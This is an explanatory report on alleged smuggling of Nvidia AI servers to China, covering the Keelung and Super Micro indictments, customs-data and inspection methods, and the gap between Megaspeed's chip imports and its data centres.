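On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced an indictment over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached China and Taiwanese authorities intercepted the other 56, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). Singapore's investigators, by contrast, have not been able to account for every server in their case.

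The evidence seems to include records of the resale. Prosecutors estimate that the defendants made more than $21.2 million in illicit profit from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 on each, which they could hardly calculate without some idea of the purchase and resale prices. Sales records can show that a Chinese buyer paid and perhaps that it took delivery. An investigator would still need a delivery address or someone who has seen the machines to find out which data centre has them.

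At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s. That is fewer than the 1,776 chips that reached China in the Houston case, but each B300 does more than twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so the 592 would be equivalent to roughly 1,300 to 1,500 H100s.

The defendants include one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes several of the accused as senior managers at Taiwanese firms and at the Taiwan branches of international companies. ABC News and Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, report that prosecutors charged nine people, while Focus Taiwan and EconoTimes report eight.

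The charges are untested, and an employee's indictment is not an accusation against the employer. But if prosecutors are right about the staff, the case exposes a weakness in sellers' checks on buyers, which depend on the sellers' own employees to pass on the answers honestly. The suppliers are the alleged victims of the fraud in the Singapore case, but some of their staff are among the accused in Keelung, so Nvidia and Super Micro cannot simply rely on their own files to show what the buyer said. Taiwanese prosecutors have an advantage over Singapore's because the accused managers worked in Taiwan, where prosecutors can question them and search their offices.

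A related inquiry concerns Apex Logistics, a freight company. Freight companies keep waybills, collection times and delivery addresses, which may show where a shipment went after the seller's paperwork ends. Like the New York logistics company in the Houston case, they may know very little about what they carry, so the inquiry alone is not evidence that Apex knew of any diversion.

### Looking for diverted chips in customs data

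Researchers don't have an informant or the power to search offices, as Singapore's police did, so some look for diverted chips in customs data. They start with tariff codes, the numbers that importers and exporters use to describe goods to customs. Almost every country takes the first six digits from a shared list called the Harmonized System, and many add their own digits after those. A bare processor usually falls under 8542.31, a circuit board or card carrying one under 8473.30 or 8471.80, and a complete server under 8471.50.

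None of these codes is specific to AI chips. Code 8473.30 covers many other computer parts, and 8471.50 includes ordinary office servers, so an analyst who adds up everything under a tariff code will count a great deal of lawful trade that has nothing to do with AI. A tariff code is also different from the export control classification number on a US export declaration.

Shipment-level records are more precise. Each covers a single customs entry and typically gives the date, sender, recipient, quantity, declared value and a short description of the goods. If the sender wrote "H100" in the description, an analyst can find the shipment by searching for that term. This method works for only some routes, because data companies sell some countries' records while other countries keep theirs confidential.

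C4ADS used such records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their total declared value was about $13.4 million, roughly a thirtieth of the sum in the Singapore case. The average was about $268,000 a shipment, less than the price of one eight-H100 server, so most of these shipments were probably small.

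C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it considers its total almost certainly too low. The method is more likely to catch careless or confident exporters, because a company that writes "H100" on a form for Hong Kong either doesn't know about the controls or doesn't expect anyone to check. In the Houston case, the New York shipping company wrote "adapters", so a search for Nvidia products would not have found its declarations. The 50 shipments are good evidence that the routes exist, but not of how many chips move through them. They are C4ADS's own findings, and no court has examined them.

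Another technique compares mirror statistics, which are two countries' records of the same trade. One country's exports to a partner should appear in the partner's records as imports. Suppose Malaysia records $40 million of server exports to China in a month, and China records $100 million of server imports from Malaysia. The $60 million difference might be servers that left Malaysia under another description or with another declared destination.

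Export and import figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Goods that leave in one month may arrive in the next, and import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so China might list a Taiwanese server that came through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan. Many countries also leave out goods that only pass through a port on the way elsewhere.

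A smuggler can also defeat the comparison by declaring the servers as "adapters" in both countries. The two sets of figures then agree and there is no gap under the server codes, so mirror statistics work best when goods are misdeclared at only one border.

### Malaysia's imports in April 2025

In April 2025, Malaysia recorded $2.74 billion of imports from Taiwan of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes Nvidia's AI accelerators. At $400,000 for eight chips, the price in the Malaysian broker's order, that would pay for about 6,850 servers with almost 55,000 chips. Malaysia was a known route to China, but a surge in imports doesn't by itself show how many chips were smuggled.

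But Malaysia was also building data centres fast, especially in the southern state of Johor. At ten kilowatts each, 6,850 servers would need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is plausible for an industry that was adding hundreds of megawatts. Buyers also had a lawful reason to hurry that month. A US rule from January 2025 would have limited how many AI chips countries such as Malaysia could buy, and companies would have had to comply from 15 May. The US government announced only on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule.

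Imports are only the first number in the calculation. To estimate how many servers are missing, an analyst has to subtract those that the country exported openly, those installed in its data centres and those still in storage:

missing = imported − openly exported − installed − in storage

Suppose a country imports 7,000 servers and openly exports 1,000. Six months later, its data centres have installed 4,500 and its warehouses hold another 1,200, leaving 300 unaccounted for. If the true number installed is 10 per cent higher than the count, it is 4,950 and the shortage disappears. Even if a shortage remained after such checks, it would not show where the missing servers went.

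Customs agencies can supply the first two numbers. Few countries publish the others, and data-centre operators often treat them as commercial secrets. The calculation is more practical for a single company, such as Megaspeed, because investigators can compare its import records with the chips in the data centres it uses.

National totals are also too large to reveal diversion on the scale of the Keelung case. Even at $500,000 each, the 74 servers that allegedly entered China would be worth $37 million, or 1.4 per cent of Malaysia's imports from Taiwan in April 2025. Ordinary differences in timing could hide that amount. An accurate import record can still mislead, because it describes only one journey. For example, a rack that investigators traced in Shanghai had earlier gone to Malaysia.

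### Permits and trackers

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or sending them through the country, requires a permit. It cited an existing law that requires companies to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that goods not on the control list are for a restricted use. Until then Malaysia had not listed these chips, so a company that sent them on to China might have broken US law without needing a Malaysian permit.

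Exporters who apply for Malaysia's permit now leave a record that investigators can compare with import data. Dishonest exporters will not apply, but Malaysian officers who find undeclared chips at a port can pursue a domestic offence without proving a breach of American rules. The permit came too late for the servers in Singapore's case, which companies bought between November 2023 and February 2025. It also does not affect remote access to chips that stay in Malaysia. Malaysia has since stepped up its investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

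Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had also secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI chips they thought likely to end up in China. Some of the trackers were in servers from Dell and Super Micro.

A tracker shows where a shipment goes even if its documents list another destination, and investigators could use one to answer the question that Singapore's police put to Malaysia. But officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves in order to track it, so trackers cannot show how common diversion is. They also follow a box or a server, not its chips, which someone can remove and install elsewhere. If a tracker reaches a Chinese city, investigators still have to find out who bought the machine and who sent it there.

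## Super Micro: what on-site inspections proved and missed

In the largest US prosecution over AI chips, prosecutors in New York allege that two managers at Super Micro, the Californian server maker, and an outside broker arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. The Commerce Department did its own inspection there that December. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already gone both times, and that the defendants had put out stand-ins.

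### The sales to Company-1

The indictment, filed on 17 March 2026, calls the buyer Company-1. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the route. The two managers allegedly told Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went to China without a licence. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a footnoted reading of the indictment.

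The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantified diversion to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers was diverted. For the rest of the period, the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, states only that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI's model therefore assumes that the defendants diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth. Reports of the newer indictment, from December 2026, describe a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers. Like the $160 million order in Houston, that sum is the size of the alleged scheme, not the value of what arrived.

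The difference matters for estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is half of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. If only the $510 million worth of servers reached China, and they held the same mix of chips, the figure would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

### The defendants and the guilty plea

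| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager of Super Micro's Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner of a Chinese electronics company | Newly charged; at large |

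Liaw, Chang and Shao are each charged with conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the United States. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun faced the same three charges in March. A court filing of 9 October showed that he had pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), so prosecutors must have added one. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November. He had already pleaded guilty by then, so that may be the date of the written terms.

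Sun's plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and two of his accounts at a Taiwanese bank remain frozen. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, four months after Liaw's next court date of 3 May, which gives prosecutors time to see how useful Sun is. The plea settles Sun's guilt but doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang knew, and a jury may discount testimony from a witness who hopes for a shorter sentence.

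Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026) describes Chang as a sales manager, a less senior title than the one prosecutors use. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the men had deceived the company too. In August 2026 the company announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026). That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager and a director until the indictment.

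### The August count and the December check

Super Micro's compliance team doubted Company-1 well before anyone counted servers. As the purchases grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang tried to remove the holds, and that Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review" (indictment, quoted in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

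David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export cases, told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems a little unfair to the compliance team. If prosecutors are right, its staff noticed that something was wrong and stopped shipments, but could not enforce the holds against a co-founder who sat on the board.

The team recorded 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes, which cites the indictment. EconoTimes also reports that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases.

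Even an honest count of 2,107 servers would have left most of the purchases unexplained. At $400,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, while Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips implies 10,000 servers with eight chips each. The auditors therefore recorded about a fifth to a third of what Company-1 had bought, depending on the price per server. The count is less odd if they were checking only certain orders or sites, which they may have been. But a seller knows how many servers it has sold to a customer, and an audit should start from that total.

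It was also odd that the servers were in a warehouse. Company-1 had supposedly bought them to use, and 2,107 of them would have cost more than $800 million. A cloud operator earns nothing from stored servers, and they lose value as newer models come out. The delay can have honest causes, such as an unfinished data hall or a late power connection. An auditor can check these with the landlord or the electricity supplier, who have no stake in the sale of the servers. At about ten kilowatts each, 6,250 servers would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. Calling the data centre also makes a false lease much harder for a buyer to pass off.

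The December inspection was a post-shipment verification, an end-use check that the Commerce Department makes after goods arrive. Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the August stand-ins. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them on 18 December, the day before the inspection, and Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not report the result. The people at the warehouse clearly knew when the inspectors were coming, given the timing of the preparations.

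The cameras gave prosecutors better evidence than a count could, because they recorded people at work when no inspector was there. An inspector normally sees only what the host has prepared. Exporters who want to verify a warehouse might learn more from the previous month's camera footage and gate records than from a tour of the shelves, if they get the recordings from the building's owner rather than the tenant.

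### What a visit can establish

An inspector who reports that "the servers are there" may mean any of four things. Each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the right number of servers is at the site | A count on a day the host did not choose, compared with the seller's full list | Whether they are the servers sold, or real at all |
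| Identity: these are the servers sold | A number read electronically from each chip and matched to the maker's records | Whether they can do useful work |
| Working order: the servers run | Machines switched on and given a test calculation | Whether they will stay |
| Continued presence: the servers stay | Repeat visits at irregular intervals, or signals from the chips between visits | Who uses them over the network |

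The alleged stand-ins could pass an inspection that only counted boxes. They did not work, so inspectors could have exposed any one of them by switching it on or trying to read the identity of the chips inside. A printed serial number is weaker evidence because it is part of the label, not the chip. The safest check is to have the chip itself supply an identity that only the manufacturer could have given it. Nvidia and others are developing ways to do this, which could also help show where a chip is.

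A server with eight H100s draws several times as much power as an ordinary household socket can supply and needs strong cooling, so inspectors can't just plug it in where it is stored. A warehouse may have no suitable power supply at all. The inspectors would have to take a few servers to a data centre, or record everything in boxes as unverified and come back when the buyer has installed it. The return visit would annoy a buyer in good faith but cost them little. In a working data centre, a tenant may be using every chip, and the operator will not want to interrupt a training run for an inspector. Inspectors can read a chip's identity quickly and without much disturbance to the tenant's work, but they need the chip to be free to run a test calculation.

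Surprise inspections are also hard to arrange. Government inspectors working abroad normally need the host country's agreement, and someone at the site has to let them in. A seller can include a right of entry at short notice in the sales contract, but this binds only its own customer. If that customer resells the servers or keeps them in a colocation provider's building, the seller needs the same promise from the new owner or the provider. A day's notice is still far better than two weeks', because moving 2,107 servers into a warehouse takes many lorries, and filling it with convincing substitutes takes longer unless they are already in the building.

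The inspectors' independence also matters. Super Micro's auditors worked for a company that stood to lose a $2.5 billion customer, and one of the men accused of misleading them was their superior. An auditor paid by the buyer has a similar conflict of interest. Commerce Department inspectors depend on neither company, but prosecutors say that stand-ins were set up for them too, so even independent inspectors need a proper test.

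Continued presence is the hardest of the four to establish, because a visit only shows where the servers are that day. Suppose inspectors find every server in place on 1 March and the owner ships them to China on 2 March. If the next visit is a year later, the servers could run in China for almost a year before anyone noticed. With a visit every three months on average, the delay would average about three months too. The dates should be unpredictable, because an owner who expects regular visits knows how long the servers can be gone before the next check. A chip that reported its location every day would make most of these visits unnecessary.

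### How many servers to test

Nobody can switch on and test 2,107 servers in an afternoon, so an inspector has to take a sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of them are fake, which is 105 machines, and that the inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Each server picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that two in a row are genuine is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, and for ten in a row it is about 60 per cent. The inspector needs a sample large enough to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

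0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That gives 59 servers. The exact number is 58, because the inspector doesn't test the same machine twice, so each genuine server tested slightly raises the share of fakes among the rest. At 15 minutes each, 58 tests would take one team about two working days.

The number depends heavily on how many fakes there are:

| Fakes among 2,107 servers | Servers to test for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
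|---|---|
| 1 | 2,002 |
| 21 (1 per cent) | 279 |
| 105 (5 per cent) | 58 |
| 211 (10 per cent) | 29 |
| 1,054 (half) | 5 |
| 2,107 (all) | 1 |

Sampling is therefore poor at catching an owner who has sold 20 servers but very good at catching one who has sold nearly all of them. The situation prosecutors describe at Company-1's warehouse is close to the bottom of the table. If most of the machines there were replicas, proper tests on five of them would almost certainly have found at least one replica.

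All of this assumes that the inspector's test detects every fake it is used on. If the inspector only glances at the case and label, and the fake has a convincing case and label, the chance of finding one is zero whether the inspector checks 58 servers or all 2,107. If the test detects half of the fakes inspected, the inspector needs to check just under 120 servers instead of 58. If it detects one in ten, the number is about 600. A larger sample can make up for a weak test, but with a useless test it may do harm, because a report that inspectors examined every server sounds more reassuring than one that they examined 58.

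The sample must also be random and drawn from the right list. If an inspector tests the 58 servers nearest the door, the host has in effect chosen the sample. If the inspector chooses from the machines on display, the result applies only to those machines. It is better to draw serial numbers from the seller's record of everything the customer has bought, and ask to see those servers. For Company-1, that list would have held at least 6,000 numbers, and the required sample would still have been 59. If Company-1 could not produce most of those 59 servers, the inspector would have known within an hour, without opening any boxes.

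### Who makes the checks

In the early 2020s BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. It had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and embassy staff and agents on short trips from the United States did some of the visits.

The six officers whom Grunewald and Fist counted in Asia are too few to do many inspections of the kind described above. Suppose that 100 sites in Asia hold enough controlled chips to be worth watching, and that each should have four visits a year. Each officer would have to make 67 of the 400 visits, or more than one a week. With travel, two days of testing and paperwork for every visit, the officers would have no time to check any other goods. They would have to choose sites by risk, and a company like Company-1, with enormous purchases and little data-centre space, ought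 to rank near the top.

Gerut reported in May 2026 that Congress had approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illegal technology exports, including money for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export control workforce. An officer in Taiwan would be well placed for cases like this one, since Super Micro shipped the servers to its own site there before delivering them to Company-1. But most of the new positions would presumably be in the United States, and more officers would not have helped much in December 2025 if they had counted boxes on a date the buyer knew in advance.

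### Shao and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the earlier one, added Shao to the case and named Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

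Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, is believed to be in China. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed's customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

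Super Micro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, about the time of the Singapore raids. According to the indictment, the defendants tried to get around it. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) recounts that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed would fail Super Micro's compliance checks and so did not count as a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. In July, prosecutors say, Liaw asked Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

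A ban on a named customer stops only the orders placed in that customer's name. To stop orders placed through other companies, the seller has to learn who is behind each new buyer. Here, the person who allegedly knew was one of the seller's own directors. Inspectors at the Japanese company's premises would have had the same difficulty as at Company-1's, unless they had tested the machines and come back later.

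Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The indictment, as quoted by Gulf News, describes it as a company that claims to run a lawful cloud business but also "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has systems for complying with US export rules, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

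Company-1 and Megaspeed are very probably different companies. Epoch AI reached that view in April 2026, noting that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres. That argument is weaker now that prosecutors accuse Liaw of obtaining Super Micro servers for Megaspeed, but the December indictment contains better evidence. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, and Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer. But Company-1 was a customer throughout that spring, taking at least $510 million worth of servers in April and May, and Super Micro was still auditing it in August. Megaspeed may still have been among the parties Company-1 was buying for.

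A week before prosecutors unsealed the new charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and found far fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported.

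## Megaspeed: comparing imports with the chips found in data centres

Journalists investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud operator, had no access to sales records, so they compared customs records of its imports with its data centres. *Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than its data centres seemed equipped to run. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any of the chips went to China illegally, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips.

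### From online games to AI chips

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, the parent sold it to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, and the business took the name Megaspeed. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled the new owner and ran Megaspeed. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, found in the Singapore company register that Megaspeed passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, in November 2023.

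Four days after the second sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. At the end of that year, Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. The Nvidia hardware it had imported by November 2025 was worth at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times as much. Megaspeed has not explained who provided the money. A young cloud operator can legitimately buy more than it has cash for, because lenders will finance chips if a large customer has signed a long rental contract.

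Most of the chips went to subsidiaries. Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, is the best documented. Megaspeed also has a second Malaysian subsidiary, MSFusion, and others in Indonesia and Thailand. According to Thairath Online, Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US rules then allowed this rental as long as the chips stayed outside China.

Megaspeed's main known supplier was Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes Aivres as an arm of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government had sanctioned for supplying supercomputers to the Chinese military. The sanctions did not cover Aivres, so it could legally buy from Nvidia and resell within the export rules. Nvidia would therefore record a sale to Aivres, although it knew the final buyer well. Alice Huang had committed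 to buying $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and attended a party with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), at a 2024 trade fair in Taipei.

### Counting the imports

The New York Times and Bloomberg each added up Megaspeed's imports and got very different totals. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gives nearly $2 billion for the Malaysian subsidiary, based on records from the trade data company ImportGenius. Bloomberg's later total of $4.6 billion comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records up to November 2025. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carried a report on the investigation, attributes those records to the company Big Trade Data. Bloomberg covered a longer period and a second country, which may account for the whole difference.

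More than half of Bloomberg's 136,000 chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the B200 and B300. The average value is about $34,000 a chip. Hao Global agreed to pay about $22,900 for each of its H100s and H200s, and Blackwell chips cost more, so the total is at least believable. Double counting wouldn't show in the average, though, because a shipment counted twice adds to both the number of chips and their total value.

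Epoch AI understands Bloomberg's reporting to suggest that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. As an illustration, suppose that 86,000 of the imported chips are at the sites and 50,000 are not. This split is assumed, and only the import total comes from customs records. A gap of 50,000 would be 28 times the number of chips that reached China in the Houston case.

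The calculation for a whole country in the Singapore and Taiwan cases works for a company too, with one extra term for double counting:

unexplained = imported − counted twice − openly exported − installed − in storage

Suppose that 12,000 of the chips entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia, so both countries recorded them as imports. Suppose also that Megaspeed openly exported 5,000 to a buyer in a third country and still has 13,000 in crates. The gap of 50,000 would then fall to 20,000. Without those three numbers, nobody can tell how much of the gap has an innocent explanation.

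The import total and the data-centre inventory must refer to the same day. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed stopped ordering in July 2025, when it had been planning to buy another $3.2 billion of Nvidia systems. Hardware already ordered could have kept arriving for months, so a summer inventory would fall short of a November import total even if every chip was in place.

Comparing the counts model by model would also help. At least 68,000 of the imported chips were Blackwells. If investigators find all the older chips in the data centres but only 30,000 Blackwells, the missing chips are all of the more powerful kind. Measured by 8-bit performance, 50,000 B200s equal more than 110,000 H100s, so the mix of models can more than double the missing computing power.

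### Where 50,000 chips could be

A gap between imports and inventory has many possible causes, and several of them could be true at once.

| Explanation | Breach of export rules? | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The chips arrived after the count | No | Customs entries dated after the inspection |
| They were moving between sites | No | Waybills and delivery receipts |
| They are in storage | No | Warehouse contract, and the serial numbers of the chips in the crates |
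| They are at a site nobody visited | No | Leases and power bills for every site |
| They are in an area closed to inspectors | Not in itself | A visit to that area |
| Two countries counted the same chips | No | Serial numbers, or Malaysian export entries |
| Analysts misread the quantities | No | Packing lists |
| Some imports replaced faulty chips | No | Warranty records |
| Megaspeed imported them for another owner | Depends on the owner | Purchase contract and payments |
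| Megaspeed resold them in the region | Depends on the buyer | Invoice and the buyer's end-user statement |
| Somebody sent them to China | Yes, without a licence | Waybills, resale records, or a serial number seen in China |

Quantities of Blackwell chips are easy to misread in customs records. Megaspeed advertised Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 of these chips. A customs entry might describe it as one machine, 18 trays of computers or 72 processors, and an analyst has to convert these to the same unit. An error in a few large shipments could change the total by thousands of chips.

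Megaspeed could easily prove most of the innocent explanations, if true. If the chips are in a warehouse, it can open the warehouse for inspection, and if they are at another site, it can produce the lease. Almost a year after Bloomberg's article, it had still only announced an inventory. That counts slightly against it, since companies under criminal investigation usually follow their lawyers' advice to disclose as little as possible.

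The last row is the hardest to prove, because the evidence is mostly in China or with freight companies. A shortage of chips at the data centres isn't enough to prove it. A perfect match wouldn't completely clear Megaspeed either, because the charges against Shao in the Super Micro case concern orders in other companies' names. Those servers may never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports, so they may not be part of the gap.

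### Power and space

The power that Megaspeed rented limits how many chips it could run. A GB200 NVL72 cabinet draws roughly 120 kilowatts at full load, or 1.67 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips, including their share of the other processors and the network equipment. If all the missing chips were Blackwells in such cabinets:

50,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 694 cabinets, and 694 × 120 kilowatts ≈ 83 megawatts

If the chips were all H100s, in servers of eight that each draw ten kilowatts, they would need about 63 megawatts. The true mix is somewhere in between, and cooling would take additional power.

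| Chips | Power if all are Blackwells | Power if all are H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (assumed missing) | 83 MW | 63 MW |
| 86,000 (assumed installed) | 143 MW | 108 MW |
| 136,000 (imported) | 227 MW | 170 MW |

Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that a campus planned for Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, will have 360 megawatts for up to 170,000 Nvidia chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. That is fairly close to 1.67 kilowatts, and is probably higher because it includes cooling and covers newer chips, so this rough check suggests that the table is about right.

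The only Megaspeed lease with a published size is for 18 megawatts, which Speedmatrix rented from DayOne Data Centers, a Singapore colocation provider. That is enough power for 150 Blackwell cabinets holding 10,800 chips in total, or 1,800 older servers holding 14,400. Even the 86,000 chips assumed to be installed would need six to eight times as much. Megaspeed also rents space elsewhere, including at a data centre in Cikarang, outside Jakarta, but the size of that space is not public.

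Investigators could finish the test if they had all the leases and added up the power capacity. If the total is around 125 megawatts, Megaspeed could run roughly the chips in its data centres but not the rest of its imports. If it is 230, Megaspeed had room for everything, and it is unclear why so much of the space is empty. A total of 60 would cast doubt on the inventory, because 60 megawatts could not power 86,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials noticed that imports did not match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, which makes a total of 230 unlikely unless it had other sites.

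Floor space is a weaker test than power. At about three square metres each, including the aisles, 694 cabinets would fit into 2,100 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Chips in crates need even less room and no power, so neither test can rule out that the chips are in storage. If Megaspeed says they are, an investigator can ask to see the contract for the building meant to house them.

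### The landlords and DayOne's break

A colocation provider knows more about a tenant's machines than the manufacturer does, though mostly how many there are rather than which ones they are. It meters electricity, often for each row of cabinets, and records who enters the building. Every machine that arrives or leaves passes through its loading dock. If Speedmatrix had leased 18 megawatts and used three, DayOne would have known within a month, and it would also have noticed lorries taking servers away.

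A provider can't see machines that never arrived, and has no reason to suspect they exist unless it knows what the tenant has imported. It usually doesn't know who paid for the machines it houses or who is using them over the network. A low electricity bill doesn't prove much either, because a new tenant may take months to fill its space. A provider could help most by sharing its meter readings and delivery records with an investigator, who can compare them with the customs entries.

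DayOne is now ending the contract. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that DayOne began telling its lenders about this on 24 November 2026, just after the US government blacklisted Speedmatrix. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States and had good reason to drop a blacklisted tenant whether or not any chips were missing, so its decision is not evidence about the gap.

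The departure could still produce some evidence, because any machines Speedmatrix has at the site must come out through the loading dock, where officials could read every serial number. If nobody does this, investigators will lose track of up to 14,400 chips.

### Who owns Megaspeed

The US licence rules also depend on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. If Megaspeed's true parent were Chinese, selling to it without a licence could have been unlawful even if all 136,000 chips were running in Malaysia. Researchers can investigate this without counting chips, but they have to identify the beneficial owner.

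The Singapore register shows that Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed and that Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both. Thairath Online names Tan as Swiftdata's owner. Singapore companies must also tell the authorities who controls them, but that list is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Tan holds the shares for somebody else. Outsiders can trace less of the chain to the earlier owner, because the British Virgin Islands has traditionally kept shareholders' names out of public view.

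Registers can also mislead about who runs a company. Liang reports that Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, so a 2024 list of directors would not have included her. But *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US and Singaporean officials interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed later announced that she had left on 30 August 2025.

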